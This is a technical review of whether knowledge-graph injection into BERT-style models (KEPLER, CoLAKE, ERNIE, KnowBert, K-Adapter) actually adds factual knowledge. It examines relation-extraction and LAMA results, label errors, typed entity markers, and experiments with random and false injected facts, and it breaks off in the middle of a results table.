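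Entity types are probably one reason, since only a few relations are plausible when the head is a person and the tail is a city. Related triples are probably another. A graph that no longer contains (Harry Potter, mother, Lily Potter) may still contain (Lily Potter, child, Harry Potter), which states the same fact in reverse. Neither team mentions removing these reversed triples.

Whether this counts as leakage is debatable. Inferring a missing fact from related ones is a legitimate use of a graph. But relation extraction is meant to find what a sentence states, and a model that guesses from the entities would be wrong whenever a sentence mentions two people without stating how they are related. FewRel does not penalise such guesses because it has no label for "no relation", whereas about 80% of the sentences in TACRED have that label. This may be one reason injection brings larger gains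 on FewRel.

Removing triples also leaves the relations themselves in the graph. The few-shot test uses relations that are absent from FewRel's training data, so KEPLER has not been trained to label sentences with them. But it has probably learned a vector for most of them from other entity pairs in Wikidata5M.

CoLAKE's pretraining also includes relation extraction itself, since the model learns to predict Wikidata relations between entities in a sentence. CoLAKE reached 72.1% without training on any FewRel examples.

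Peng and colleagues provide evidence that such practice can raise scores even when the model has little chance to memorise facts. They used Wikidata to label 867,278 Wikipedia sentences with the relation between two entities, and trained BERT to produce similar vectors for sentences with the same relation and different vectors for sentences with different relations. They replaced 70% of the entity names with a blank and excluded from the training data all entity pairs that appear in the FewRel test set.

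In the 5-way 1-shot test, this training raised BERT's accuracy from 91.1% to 95.1%, a gain about as large as KEPLER's. With the names hidden in the test as well, accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.6%. The model couldn't identify the entities, so it must have become better at recognising relations from the wording. A knowledge graph can improve relation extraction by supplying training labels, even if the model doesn't store the graph's facts.

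Practice helps more when the model gets less labelled data afterwards. On Wiki80, a supervised dataset that also comes from Wikidata, Peng and colleagues found a gain of 26.8 points with 1% of the training data, 6.4 with 10% and 0.9 with all of it. CoLAKE's gain of 5.2 points on the rearranged FewRel falls within this range, so practice could explain much of it. Sun and colleagues could have tested this with a model that had CoLAKE's pretraining task but not its entity embeddings, but they don't report one.

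### Do the gains come from the names or the text?

TACRED doesn't share FewRel's problem, because its labels come from crowd workers who read the sentences, not from Wikidata. A model can still answer partly from the names, however. Wang and colleagues therefore tested KEPLER with the two names hidden and with only the two names visible. The survey *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) uses the same two settings and reports that models sometimes did better with only the names than with only the rest of the text. Peng and colleagues ran similar tests on BERT and added two in which entity types, such as "person" or "date", replace the names. The table shows F1 on TACRED:

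| Input | BERT | KEPLER's baseline | KEPLER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence with names | 68.3 | 70.2 | 72.0 |
| Sentence with names hidden | 57.0 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
| Names only | 46.6 | 46.8 | 48.9 |
| Sentence with types instead of names | 68.6 | – | – |
| Types only | 27.7 | – | – |

KEPLER gains 0.8 points when the names are hidden and 2.1 when it is given only the names. Wang and colleagues take the first gain as evidence that KEPLER is better at extracting facts from text, and the second as evidence that it stores more facts. The sizes of the gains suggest that stored facts about the names matter more, and the first gain is so small that it may be due to chance. The variant trained with the knowledge loss alone scored 47.0 with only the names, just 0.2 above the baseline, so training on triples without ordinary text barely improved relation extraction from names alone.

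KEPLER's better score with only the names could come from having learned more about entity types, rather than the facts being tested. BERT did equally well whether it was given the names or only their types, and 95.7% of the answers it got right with names were also right with types. Peng and colleagues conclude that most of the useful information in a name is the type of the entity. KEPLER is trained on descriptions that usually begin by stating what the entity is. It could therefore identify the relation between Tim Cook and Apple because it has learned that one is a businessman and the other a company, even if it hasn't learned that Cook runs Apple.

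Names alone score much higher than types alone, at 46.6 against 27.7, but part of this difference comes from quirks of the dataset. In TACRED's training data, "Washington" occurs only with the label for a person's state of residence. BERT gave that label even to a sentence stating that a woman was born in Washington state. Peng and colleagues also examined a sample of sentences that BERT got right with the names and wrong without them. In 42% of these, the wording stated the relation clearly, so they suspect that the model had used the names as a shortcut.

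Wang and colleagues also tested the original argument for injection, that text teaches a model too little about rare entities. They sorted the entity mentions in TACRED into five groups by how often Wikipedia links to the entity. For each group, they kept its names visible, hid all the others and averaged five runs. KEPLER beat its baseline by 0.6 points on the rarest fifth and by 0.1 to 0.4 points on the others. The rarest entities gain the most, but the differences are too small to support the argument much.

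### Errors in TACRED's labels

In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) asked why even the best models got almost 30% of TACRED wrong. They ran 49 models on the development and test sets, then asked trained linguists to relabel the roughly 5,000 sentences that at least half of the models got wrong. The linguists changed half of these labels, compared with 8% to 9% in a control group of easier sentences. In one case, a crowd worker had read "Alan Gross was arrested at the Havana airport" as saying that Gross lived in Havana. Correcting the test set raised the average F1 of the same 49 models from 62.1 to 70.1.

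The number of corrections is large compared with KEPLER's gain. KEPLER's recall is 2.9 points above the baseline's on the 3,325 sentences in the original test set that state a relation, so it found about 96 more of them. Alt and colleagues changed the labels of 998 test sentences. These changes need not favour either model, but they could easily increase or remove KEPLER's lead.

KnowBert outscored SpanBERT on both the original labels (71.5 to 70.8) and the corrected ones (79.3 to 78.0). SpanBERT is a variant of BERT that learns to predict whole hidden phrases, and in this test it was given entity types instead of names. When Alt and colleagues weighted each sentence by how many of the 49 models had failed on it, SpanBERT led by 61.9 to 58.7, which suggests that KnowBert's advantage comes from the easier sentences.

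Another of their tests supports the same explanation. For relations between two entities of the same type, such as two people, they deleted every word before the first name and after the second. KnowBert's F1 fell only from 89.4 to 83.8, while SpanBERT's fell from 89.2 to 58.2. Apparently KnowBert could rely on the names, while SpanBERT needed the rest of the sentence.

For *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) had crowd workers relabel the whole TACRED dataset, with stricter checks on the workers' accuracy. The new labels differ from the old ones in 23.9% of the sentences, and three quarters of the changes are from "no relation" to a specific relation. Not every change corrects an error, because Stoica and colleagues also changed some definitions. For example, a label that used to require an organisation's headquarters now covers any branch or office. They also dropped sentences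 with badly marked names, which left 91,467 sentences.

The new labels don't raise all scores equally. SpanBERT gained 15.6 points, and its lead over PA-LSTM, an older recurrent network, grew from 3.5 to 5.9 points. On relations between two people, PA-LSTM went from ten points ahead of C-GCN, a model that uses the grammatical structure of the sentence, to one point behind. Differences of one or two points on the original TACRED are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

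### Typed entity markers

If the type of an entity is most of what a name contributes, one can simply write the type into the sentence. Zhou and Chen (2021), in *An Improved Baseline for Sentence-level Relation Extraction*, did this with typed entity markers. They turned "Bill was born in Seattle" into

@ * person * Bill @ was born in # ^ city ^ Seattle #

The symbols show where each name begins and ends, and the word before the name gives its type. TACRED already supplies the types, which come from an automatic tagger, so the method needs no knowledge graph or further pretraining. *A Frustratingly Easy Approach for Entity and Relation Extraction* (2020) had already reported that typed markers raised F1 by 5.0 and 7.4 points on two other datasets, compared with using no markers.

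Zhou and Chen compared their method with KnowBert and LUKE. LUKE adds frequent entities to its vocabulary, with their own embeddings, and learns to predict them in pretraining. The scores are F1:

| Model | TACRED | Re-TACRED |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, plain markers | 68.4 | 87.7 |
| BERT-base, typed markers | 71.5 | 87.9 |
| KnowBert | 71.5 | – |
| RoBERTa-large, plain markers | 70.7 | 90.5 |
| LUKE | 72.7 | 90.3 |
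| RoBERTa-large, typed markers | 74.6 | 91.1 |

On TACRED, adding a few words to the input to mark entity types helped at least as much as injection. These typed markers raise BERT's score by 3.1 points to 71.5, the same as KnowBert's, and with them RoBERTa-large beats LUKE by 1.9 points. KnowBert's score also depends partly on types, which Peters and colleagues included in its input. When Wang and colleagues tested the Wikipedia version of KnowBert without types, it scored 68.5.

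RoBERTa-large scored 74.6 when Zhou and Chen marked the types with punctuation and ordinary words, but 71.0 when they used newly created special tokens, which start with random vectors that the model has to learn during fine-tuning. This change in formatting alone made a difference of 3.6 points, twice KEPLER's lead over its baseline. Wang and colleagues marked the names with special tokens in all their models, so their baseline might also have improved with better markers.

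The advantage of typed markers mostly disappears on Re-TACRED, where they add 0.2 points to BERT-base and 0.6 to RoBERTa-large. To test whether label errors were the cause, Zhou and Chen trained on the original TACRED but tested only on sentences whose label was the same in both datasets. The gains from types fell from 3.1–3.9 points to 0.5–1.5. Zhou and Chen suspect that some crowd workers chose a label based on the two names without reading the whole sentence. A model that relies heavily on the entities would then score well by repeating the workers' mistakes.

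The same explanation may apply to knowledge injection. LUKE leads RoBERTa-large with plain markers by 2.0 points on TACRED but trails it by 0.2 on Re-TACRED. KEPLER's lead on TACRED is about as large as LUKE's, but Zhou and Chen didn't test whether it holds on Re-TACRED.

Models can still benefit from seeing entity names. Zhou and Chen also tested on sentences whose entities never appear in the training data, so the models couldn't rely on names memorised from it. On the Re-TACRED version of this test, BERT-large scored 89.8 with names and types and 85.6 with types alone. Even without injected triples, BERT had evidently learned something useful about these names from ordinary text or could infer it from their spelling.

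## Do the models recall more facts after injection?

On LAMA, a fill-in-the-gap benchmark, KEPLER recalls slightly more facts than its continued-training baseline and CoLAKE recalls clearly more than RoBERTa, but both score below plain BERT. LAMA tests recall more directly than relation extraction does. In relation extraction, the sentence usually states the answer, so a better score doesn't show that a model has stored more facts. Another test compares a model's entity vectors before and after injection. The results date from 2019 to 2022.

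### How LAMA tests recall

Petroni and colleagues made LAMA's questions by writing one template for each relation, such as "[X] was born in [Y]", and putting a gap in place of the tail. The largest part of LAMA, T-REx, has 34,039 facts from 41 Wikidata relations. Google-RE has 5,527 facts about dates of birth and places of birth and death. The other two parts contain 11,458 common-sense facts and 305 rewritten quiz questions.

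For each gap, the model ranks a fixed list of about 21,000 words. Precision at one is the share of gaps for which the right word comes first. The published score is the average of this share across relations, so a relation with 200 facts counts as much as one with 1,000.

A model can score well on LAMA without knowing anything about the entity in the question. Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation, and it scored 22.0 on T-REx, compared with 31.1 for BERT-base. The baseline has an unfair advantage because it takes its frequencies from the test answers, but it shows how much of a LAMA score may come from guessing common answers.

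Using a single template, by contrast, can underestimate what a model knows. Petroni and colleagues found that other wordings gave better results for some relations and worse for others, so a model may know a fact and still fail on LAMA's wording. They therefore regard the scores as a lower bound.

### Questions that a name gives away

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) reports that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. The correct answer was probably based on the name too.

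To remove such questions, Poerner and colleagues built LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") with two filters:

1. The first deletes a question if the entity's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". This removes 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.
2. The second applies to questions about people's languages, nationalities and places of birth and death. It asks BERT to complete "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and then does the same for "Marais". If the right answer is among BERT's top three guesses for either name, it deletes the question.

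The table shows precision at one for T-REx and Google-RE combined. All the models are the size of BERT-base, and KnowBert is the version with both Wikipedia and WordNet.

| Model | All questions | After the first filter | After both (LAMA-UHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 29.2 | 22.3 | 20.2 |
| ERNIE | 30.4 | 25.5 | 24.7 |
| KnowBert | 31.7 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| E-BERT | 36.2 | 32.6 | 31.1 |

BERT loses almost a third of its score. ERNIE and KnowBert lose less, so their leads over BERT grow from 1.2 and 2.5 points to more than 4. The second filter is biased against BERT because it uses BERT's associations to choose which questions to delete. But most of the growth in ERNIE's lead comes from the first filter, which doesn't depend on any model. On questions about native languages, applying both filters lowers BERT's score from 72.2 to 45.8 but ERNIE's only from 85.5 to 83.6, so ERNIE evidently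 has real information about these people.

ERNIE need not store this information in its network, however, because it receives an entity embedding along with the question and can look up part of the answer in a table. KnowBert's result is harder to explain. On questions about entities in its dictionary, it only tied with BERT at 32.0 before filtering, so its lead on the full set must come largely from entities without embeddings. Both models also ignore capital letters, unlike the BERT in this comparison, and choose from a shorter list of about 18,000 words, which Poerner and colleagues say should help them.

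E-BERT has the best scores, although it uses no triples and no further training of BERT. Its entity embeddings come from Wikipedia2Vec, a method that learns vectors for words and entities together from Wikipedia's text and links. Poerner and colleagues fitted a matrix W that turns the Wikipedia2Vec vector of an ordinary word into BERT's vector for the same word:

minimise Σ ‖W v(x) − b(x)‖²

Here v(x) and b(x) are the two vectors for word x, and the sum runs over all words in both vocabularies. Because Wikipedia2Vec places entities in the same space as words, the same matrix turns the vector for Jean Marais into one that BERT can take as input. E-BERT puts this vector in front of his name in the question. E-BERT outscored ERNIE by 5.8 points on questions generated mostly from Wikidata triples, even though ERNIE's embeddings come from Wikidata. Entity embeddings can therefore help with recall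 even when they aren't trained on a knowledge graph.

### KEPLER and CoLAKE on LAMA

Wang et al. tested KEPLER and Sun et al. tested CoLAKE on both versions of LAMA. KEPLER has no entity embeddings to look up, and CoLAKE's encoder can answer LAMA questions without using its entity embeddings, so these scores are better evidence of what the networks themselves have stored.

| Model | Reported in | T-REx | T-REx, UHN | Google-RE | Google-RE, UHN |
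|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Both papers | 24.7 | 17.0 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Continued-training baseline | KEPLER | 23.2 | 15.7 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| KEPLER | KEPLER | 24.6 | 16.5 | 7.3 | 3.3 |
| KEPLER, Wikidata and WordNet | KEPLER | 24.4 | 17.1 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| BERT | KEPLER | 31.1 | 21.8 | 9.8 | 4.7 |
| CoLAKE | CoLAKE | 28.8 | 20.4 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| K-Adapter (large) | CoLAKE | 29.1 | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
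| BERT | CoLAKE | 32.5 | 23.3 | 11.4 | 5.7 |

KEPLER beats its baseline by 1.4 points on T-REx and 0.8 on the filtered version, and Wang and colleagues conclude that it integrates factual knowledge better. But the released RoBERTa, without any extra training, scores 24.7 and 17.0, slightly above KEPLER on both. Further training on text lowered RoBERTa's T-REx score, and adding the triples roughly made up for the loss. The T-REx gain is small for ten passes over 20 million triples, given that T-REx and Wikidata5M both come from Wikidata and probably share many facts. KEPLER's largest gain, from 8.0 to 14.3, is on the 305 quiz questions and equals about 19 more correct answers.

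CoLAKE gains more, scoring 4.1 points above RoBERTa on T-REx and 3.4 above it on the filtered version. CoLAKE again has no continued-training baseline, so some of this gain could come from further training on Wikipedia. In KEPLER's baseline, however, such training raised the Google-RE score by 1.7 points but lowered the T-REx score by 1.5, so the graph probably contributed to CoLAKE's gain on T-REx. CoLAKE is pretrained on a task similar to these tests, predicting hidden words and entities with triples in the input.

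K-Adapter's score is not comparable with the others because the model uses the large version of RoBERTa and, as Sun and colleagues point out, its training data include part of T-REx.

Training a model more directly on recall works better still. *DKPLM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used the same graph and almost the same Wikipedia text as CoLAKE, and also started from RoBERTa's base version. It injected triples only for entities that its scoring method classed as rare, and trained the model to produce the name of one entity from the other entity and the relation. DKPLM scored 32.0 on T-REx and 22.9 on the filtered version, 7.3 and 5.9 points above RoBERTa. A RoBERTa model can thus store many more of these facts than KEPLER's training put into it, although this comparison also lacks a continued-training baseline. DKPLM's T-REx score is still just below BERT's 32.5.

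### Why does BERT score higher than RoBERTa?

RoBERTa beats BERT on TACRED but trails it by 6 to 8 points on T-REx. Wang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues and the DKPLM paper all suggest that the models' different vocabularies may explain the gap on T-REx.

RoBERTa has a larger vocabulary than BERT, and Petroni and colleagues had warned that a larger vocabulary makes it harder to rank the right word first. The two models also split words differently, so a word that is one token for BERT may be several for RoBERTa, and LAMA accepts only single-token answers. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020) dropped about 15% of the questions for this reason before testing RoBERTa, and warns against comparing its scores with BERT's.

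But these two effects can't explain the whole gap. Sun and colleagues made all their models choose from the same list of about 18,000 tokens, and BERT still led RoBERTa by 7.8 points. The vocabulary could still matter in other ways, for instance because RoBERTa splits the entity names in the questions differently. Testing this would require training the same model with both vocabularies, which none of the three papers does.

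The length of the list seems to affect BERT's score. The KEPLER paper gives 31.1, the score Petroni and colleagues published for their list of 21,000 words, while Sun and colleagues got 32.5 with their shorter list. The two papers describe their averages differently, but they report identical scores for RoBERTa, so the averaging method probably doesn't explain the difference.

If the way a model splits words can change its score by several points, LAMA can't rank models with different vocabularies by how much they know. Wang and colleagues agree, and call the result another sign of the weakness of LAMA-style tests. Comparisons between models that start from the same encoder are more reliable, and in that comparison KEPLER gains 1.4 points.

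### Does a right answer mean that the model knows the fact?

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, changed LAMA's questions in two ways, the first of which was to add a negation. BERT-large completes both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". For T-REx relations in which many heads share one tail, its first answer was the same with and without the negation 45% of the time.

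Kassner and Schütze then took questions that BERT had answered correctly and put a wrong answer in front of each one. BERT had correctly given Moscow as Anatoly Alexine's birthplace, but with "Kiev?" in front of the question it answered "Kiev". It got about 60% of these many-to-one T-REx questions wrong when the added word was one to which it already assigned a fairly high probability, and 22% wrong when the word was random. They conclude that BERT's answers come from something closer to shallow pattern matching than to recall of learned facts.

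The second experiment doesn't quite support this conclusion. BERT gave the right answer before the distraction, so it may have stored the fact but failed to use it reliably. The negation test is stronger evidence, because a model that understood "cannot" would not answer "fly". Kassner and Schütze also trained BERT on positive and negative sentences about an artificial world of 200 subjects and 20 adjectives. It memorised 90% of the training sentences but got only 20% of new ones right. After fine-tuning to judge sentences as true or false, it got all of them right.

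*Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, takes such results as a sign that explicit training on a graph's facts could make recall less sensitive to wording. Ordinary LAMA scores would not show such a benefit. Neither the KEPLER nor the CoLAKE paper reports results on the negated or misprimed questions.

A model like K-BERT, which writes triples into its input, could answer LAMA questions by copying from them, so a high score would be weak evidence of what it had stored. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021) reports that adding a relevant passage to LAMA's questions raised precision from 30.4 to 41.4. Almost all of the improvement came from passages that contained the answer, and passages without it slightly lowered the score. When the answer was hidden in the passage, precision was still 35.7, partly because the model could often work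 out the hidden word from the rest.

### A test that compares entity vectors

Hou and colleagues wanted a test that needs no templates, since nobody can write a template for every relation in a large graph. The usual alternative is to train a simple classifier on the model's vectors to predict whether a triple holds, once before injection and once after. When they repeated this 100 times with different random seeds, the result was stable for only about 10% of the triples.

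Their own method, the Graph Convolution Simulator, tries to reproduce what injection did to the vectors. Each entity i has a vector xᵢ from the original model, the average over the tokens of its name, and another from the injected model. A small network receives the original vectors and learns to produce output that carries as much information as possible about the new ones. Its middle layer lets each entity draw only on itself and its direct neighbours in the graph:

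yᵢ = f(aᵢᵢ W xᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼ W xⱼ)

The sum runs over the neighbours j, W is a learned matrix and f is a non-linear function. The attention weights a are positive and add up to 1 for each entity. The weight between Tim Cook and Apple rises if Apple's old vector helps to reproduce Tim Cook's new one, and Hou and colleagues infer from this that injection has linked the two entities.

They count a triple as absorbed if its weight exceeds 0.1. Suppose Tim Cook has a weight of 0.75 on himself, 0.20 on Apple and 0.05 on his university. The triple about Apple counts as absorbed, but the one about the university doesn't. Injection has barely changed an entity if the entity's weight on itself exceeds 0.9, and the entity counts as forgotten if that weight is below 0.1.

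### Which triples did ERNIE and K-Adapter absorb?

Hou and colleagues estimate that ERNIE and K-Adapter both absorbed roughly 20% to 30% of the triples. Their detailed figure for K-Adapter, 28.9%, falls in that range. For ERNIE they count entities instead of triples, and give the share absorbed as 61.7% in one place and 68.4% in another.

K-Adapter absorbed fewer than 0.01% of the triples about dates of birth and death, compared with 11% for places of birth. Hou and colleagues suggest that language models handle time and numbers badly. Other models also did poorly on LAMA's 1,825 questions about birth dates, scoring little or no better than the 1.9 achieved by always guessing the most common date. Poerner and colleagues measured 1.6 for BERT, 1.9 for ERNIE and 2.4 for KnowBert.

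To check their method, Hou and colleagues retrained K-Adapter on only the sentences that matched absorbed triples, about 10% of its corpus. Its F1 on the entity typing test Open Entity was 75.95, compared with 75.94 after training on the full corpus, and its score on a second typing test fell by 0.1. Training on the other 90% gave worse results, so the method seems to pick out the useful sentences. But entity typing doesn't require a model to recall the facts in those sentences.

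In another check, the researchers removed the Open Entity test examples that matched knowledge the models had absorbed. ERNIE's F1 fell by 22.7 points, as expected, but K-Adapter's fell by only 0.35. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have changed what K-Adapter had absorbed.

They also found no correlation (−0.0055) between the number of sentences that state a fact and its attention weight, and conclude that a larger corpus alone may not improve injection. An experiment that trained on more sentences per fact would give stronger evidence. Well-known entities tend to have more sentences, but they also tend to have more neighbours to split their attention among, which could hide a benefit from repetition.

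Since the weights add up to 1, no entity can give more than nine neighbours a weight above the 0.1 threshold, even if it has thousands. K-Adapter's absorption rate is 59% for pairs of entities linked only to each other and 24% for triples between well-connected ones. Hou and colleagues conclude that K-Adapter has trouble with complex structures, but a fixed threshold would produce some of this difference by itself. They chose 0.1 for convenience, and a slightly different value would change which facts count as absorbed. The triple (Adam Smith, place of birth, Kirkcaldy) passes with 0.108, while the one that places the Mauna Kea Observatory in Hawaii fails with 0.060.

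The method also ignores the label and direction of each relation. It can detect that injection linked Tim Cook to Apple, but not whether the model learned that he runs the company or that he founded it. The model may therefore be unable to produce a fact even when the method counts its triple as absorbed.

### Did injection erase earlier knowledge?

The same method classes 35% of entities as forgotten in K-Adapter and 32% in ERNIE. K-Adapter's figure is surprising, because RoBERTa stays frozen during injection and the prediction layer still receives RoBERTa's vectors. A low weight on the entity itself means that its neighbours' old vectors predict its new vector better than its own old vector does, and the information may still be elsewhere in the model. Entities with many neighbours are also more likely to fall below the threshold, and K-Adapter's rate is higher for them, at 41%.

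LAMA's results for individual relations show losses more directly. ERNIE beat BERT at naming the continent where a place lies, scoring 66.8 to BERT's 25.4. But it scored 1.0 to BERT's 16.5 at naming the country where a work such as a television show was created, and 0.2 to BERT's 61.6 at naming what something is named after. ERNIE ignores capital letters, but that can't be the main reason for these losses, since KnowBert also ignores them and scored 30.8 and 63.7 on the same two relations.

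Some of these failures don't reflect lost knowledge. The prompt "Hamburg Airport is named after ___" contains its own answer, so a model that fails on it has stopped copying the name rather than forgotten a fact. Failures on the country questions are more likely to reflect forgetting, but LAMA has only one template for them, and ERNIE might have answered a different wording correctly.

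## Do the gains depend on the injected facts being relevant and true?

On most tasks researchers have checked, the gains hardly depend on whether the injected facts are relevant or true. In one 2023 experiment, random triples and plain noise gave almost the same scores as triples about the entities in the sentence. In another, models trained on mostly false facts did about as well as models trained on true ones. FewRel was the main exception in both, because its answers come from the graph. Neither experiment included KEPLER or CoLAKE, and neither rules out a small effect of the facts.

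### Random triples and noise

Fu and colleagues tested models that receive knowledge along with the text, and changed only the knowledge. In the aligned condition, a model received triples or entity embeddings that matched the sentence, as its designers intended. In the random condition, it received others from the same graph, so a sentence about Tim Cook might come with the fact that paracetamol treats colds. In the noise condition, it received random numbers from a normal distribution. They used each condition in both fine-tuning and testing, and averaged five runs with different random seeds.

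Besides K-BERT, ERNIE and KnowBert, Fu and colleagues tested LUKE and KeBioLM, a biomedical model that mixes in entity embeddings from a large medical vocabulary. The tasks included SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and WiC, where it judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The table shows accuracy for WiC and F1 for everything else. Fu and colleagues copied the scores for models without injected knowledge from earlier papers.

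| Model and task | Without injection | Aligned | Random | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical names, MedicalKG | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| K-BERT, medical names, CN-DBpedia | 92.5 | 93.48 | 93.55 | 93.80 |
| K-BERT, financial names, HowNet | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| K-BERT, financial names, CN-DBpedia | 86.1 | 87.37 | 87.46 | 87.10 |
| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | – |
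| KeBioLM, gene names | 83.8 | 83.99 | 83.25 | – |
| LUKE, SQuAD | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |
| KnowBert, WiC | – | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |
| ERNIE, Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, TACRED | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | – |
| ERNIE, FewRel | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | – |

Outside FewRel, aligned knowledge never beats random knowledge by as much as one point, and in several rows it scores lower. On medical names with MedicalKG, the aligned triples lead by 0.11 points. Scores vary by 0.2 to 0.3 between runs, so the true advantage could still be about half a point, which is a third of K-BERT's lead over BERT. The same rough calculation for ERNIE on Open Entity also allows about half a point, out of a lead of 1.8. Relevance could therefore explain some of these gains, but not most of them.

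Noise did slightly worse than words on the financial task, by 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is larger than the variation between runs of about 0.1 to 0.2. K-BERT evidently benefits from real words on this task, even when they are unrelated to the sentence.

The TACRED result for ERNIE is weak evidence. Even with aligned entities, ERNIE scored 2.2 points below plain BERT and 4.2 below its published score, and the five runs varied by 3.6 points. Fine-tuning probably went wrong in some of them. Fu and colleagues suggest that TACRED's label errors may be the cause, but ERNIE scored 68.0 with the same labels in its original paper, and Cao and colleagues got 66.9 in their runs.

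In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, a fine-tuned ERNIE made almost no use of its entity embeddings. They ran the model on the same test sentences twice, once with aligned entities and once with random ones. On TACRED, more than 99.6% of its predictions were the same in both runs. On Open Entity, the start token's vectors from the two runs generally had a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

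### What the random condition leaves in place

Fu and colleagues changed the injected knowledge only from fine-tuning onwards. ERNIE, KnowBert, LUKE and KeBioLM had already been pretrained with the correct entities, and they kept whatever they had learned from them when the random entities were introduced. The experiment therefore tests whether a model needs the right facts beside the sentence while it does a task, but it can't show whether the right facts mattered in pretraining. Fu and colleagues mention that injecting knowledge during pretraining has had some success.

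K-BERT has no such pretraining, so its results are the least confounded. But its tasks involve finding names, where the graph lookup may help regardless of what the triples contain, and random triples attached to the same words would preserve that help. K-BERT's visible matrix may also limit the damage from random triples.

The copied baselines are a more serious weakness. Aligned and random knowledge can be compared fairly because both scores come from the same code and settings, but neither can be compared fairly with the copied BERT score. BERT's score on TACRED, for instance, ranges from 66.0 to 68.4 in the papers discussed earlier, depending on how the names are marked. LUKE has the further problem that it builds on RoBERTa, while its baseline score of 90.9 comes from BERT-large, so RoBERTa's better pretraining could account for the whole difference. It is therefore well supported that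 random knowledge does about as well as aligned knowledge, but much less certain that it improves on no knowledge at all.

### Does injection work as data augmentation?

If noise does help, something other than facts must be responsible. Fu and colleagues propose that the noise works as data augmentation, which means varying the training examples, often by adding a little noise to each, so that a model can't just memorise them. If the numbers attached to "Tim Cook" vary slightly during training, the model has to rely on features that survive the noise, and these are more likely to hold for new sentences.

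To test this hypothesis, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned ERNIE on Open Entity and compared its loss on the training data with its loss on held-out data. A large gap is a sign of overfitting. Aligned entities, random entities and noise all narrowed the gap. Changing the size of the injected vectors also changed the gap, but sometimes lowered the score. They call their hypothesis "perhaps wild" and present it as one possibility among many.

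The hypothesis fits Open Entity, which has only 2,000 training examples and is therefore easy to overfit. It is harder to reconcile with the check on ERNIE's predictions. If the entities barely affect the output at test time, they would have to matter much more during training to act as a regulariser. Fu and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would be to train plain BERT with an ordinary regulariser, such as stronger dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), and see whether the gain is the same.

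### A smaller graph of concepts

Fu and colleagues also suspected that Wikidata contains too much information for a model to sort out during fine-tuning. They marked each entity in a sentence with its title, added its triples at the end of the text, and fed this to plain BERT. As they added more triples per entity, the difference between the results with aligned and random triples tended to shrink.

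This format provides the plain-text control that the K-BERT paper lacks, but the researchers used it on Open Entity and FewRel, not on K-BERT's Chinese tasks.

Their remedy was to inject less. They kept only an entity's title and type from Wikidata and a broader concept from WordNet, which has about 117,000 concepts compared with more than 80 million entities in Wikidata. A sentence about the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat then ends with "(Grumpy Cat cat animal)". The table shows F1 for BERT's base version, again with baselines from an earlier paper:

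| Task | BERT | Random concepts | Aligned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Entity | 73.56 | 75.09 | 75.47 |
| FewRel | 84.89 | 83.43 | 87.34 |
| TACRED | 66.00 | 61.04 | 66.54 |

Aligned concepts now lead random ones by 3.9 points on FewRel and 5.5 on TACRED, and Fu and colleagues conclude that pruning the graph is essential. Much of the wider gap arises because random concepts scored below BERT on both tasks. On TACRED, the random runs varied by 8.8 points, so at least one of them probably failed badly. Aligned concepts beat BERT by only 0.5 points on that task, which is less than the 1.4-point variation in their runs.

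The same figures are evidence against the augmentation hypothesis, at least as a general explanation. Random concepts are as good a source of variation as random triples, yet on FewRel they lowered BERT's score by 1.5 points.

The remedy mostly adds the entity's type. Typed entity markers add it with a single word and no graph, and they helped BERT more on TACRED. The paper's claim that the remedy works with most injection methods goes beyond its experiments, which covered only plain BERT and ChatGPT. On 50 sentences from TACRED, ChatGPT got 44 right without triples, 44 with all the Wikidata triples and 46 with concepts.

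### Pretraining on false facts

The experiment by Cao and colleagues covers the stage that Fu and colleagues left out. They falsified the source of knowledge, repeated the pretraining and then compared the models with others that had learned from the true source. They swapped people, places and organisations for others of the same type or of a different type (Bill Gates or Microsoft for Tim Cook), which was enough to change most of the training data:

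| Model | Source of facts | Training instances | Share falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained from scratch | Wikipedia paragraphs | 14.5 million | 93.1% |
| ERNIE | Entity embeddings beside the text | 6.1 million | 90.8% |
| K-Adapter | Sentences matched with triples | 5.6 million | 84.3% |

BERT is not an injected model and is included here to show the effect of false text. The paper first uses LAMA to check that the false facts had entered the models. BERT's score fell from 28.2 to 11.6 after same-type swaps and to 10.3 after different-type swaps. ERNIE's fell from 29.2 to 25.3 and 25.7, respectively. The paper gives no LAMA score for K-Adapter, so there is no direct evidence that its stored facts changed.

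Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned each model five times on a range of tasks. CoNLL-2003 tests entity recognition, ACE 2005 tests relation extraction, and FIGER tests entity typing. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google, FEVER tests whether a model can tell if a claim is true, and CosmosQA tests common sense in reading.

| Model | Task | True facts | Same-type swaps | Different-type swaps |
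|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | CoNLL-2003 | 91.37 | 91.22 | 91.18 |
| BERT | ACE 2005 | 72.93 | 73.12 | 73.86 |
| BERT | Natural Questions | 50.36 | 50.38 | 50.34 |
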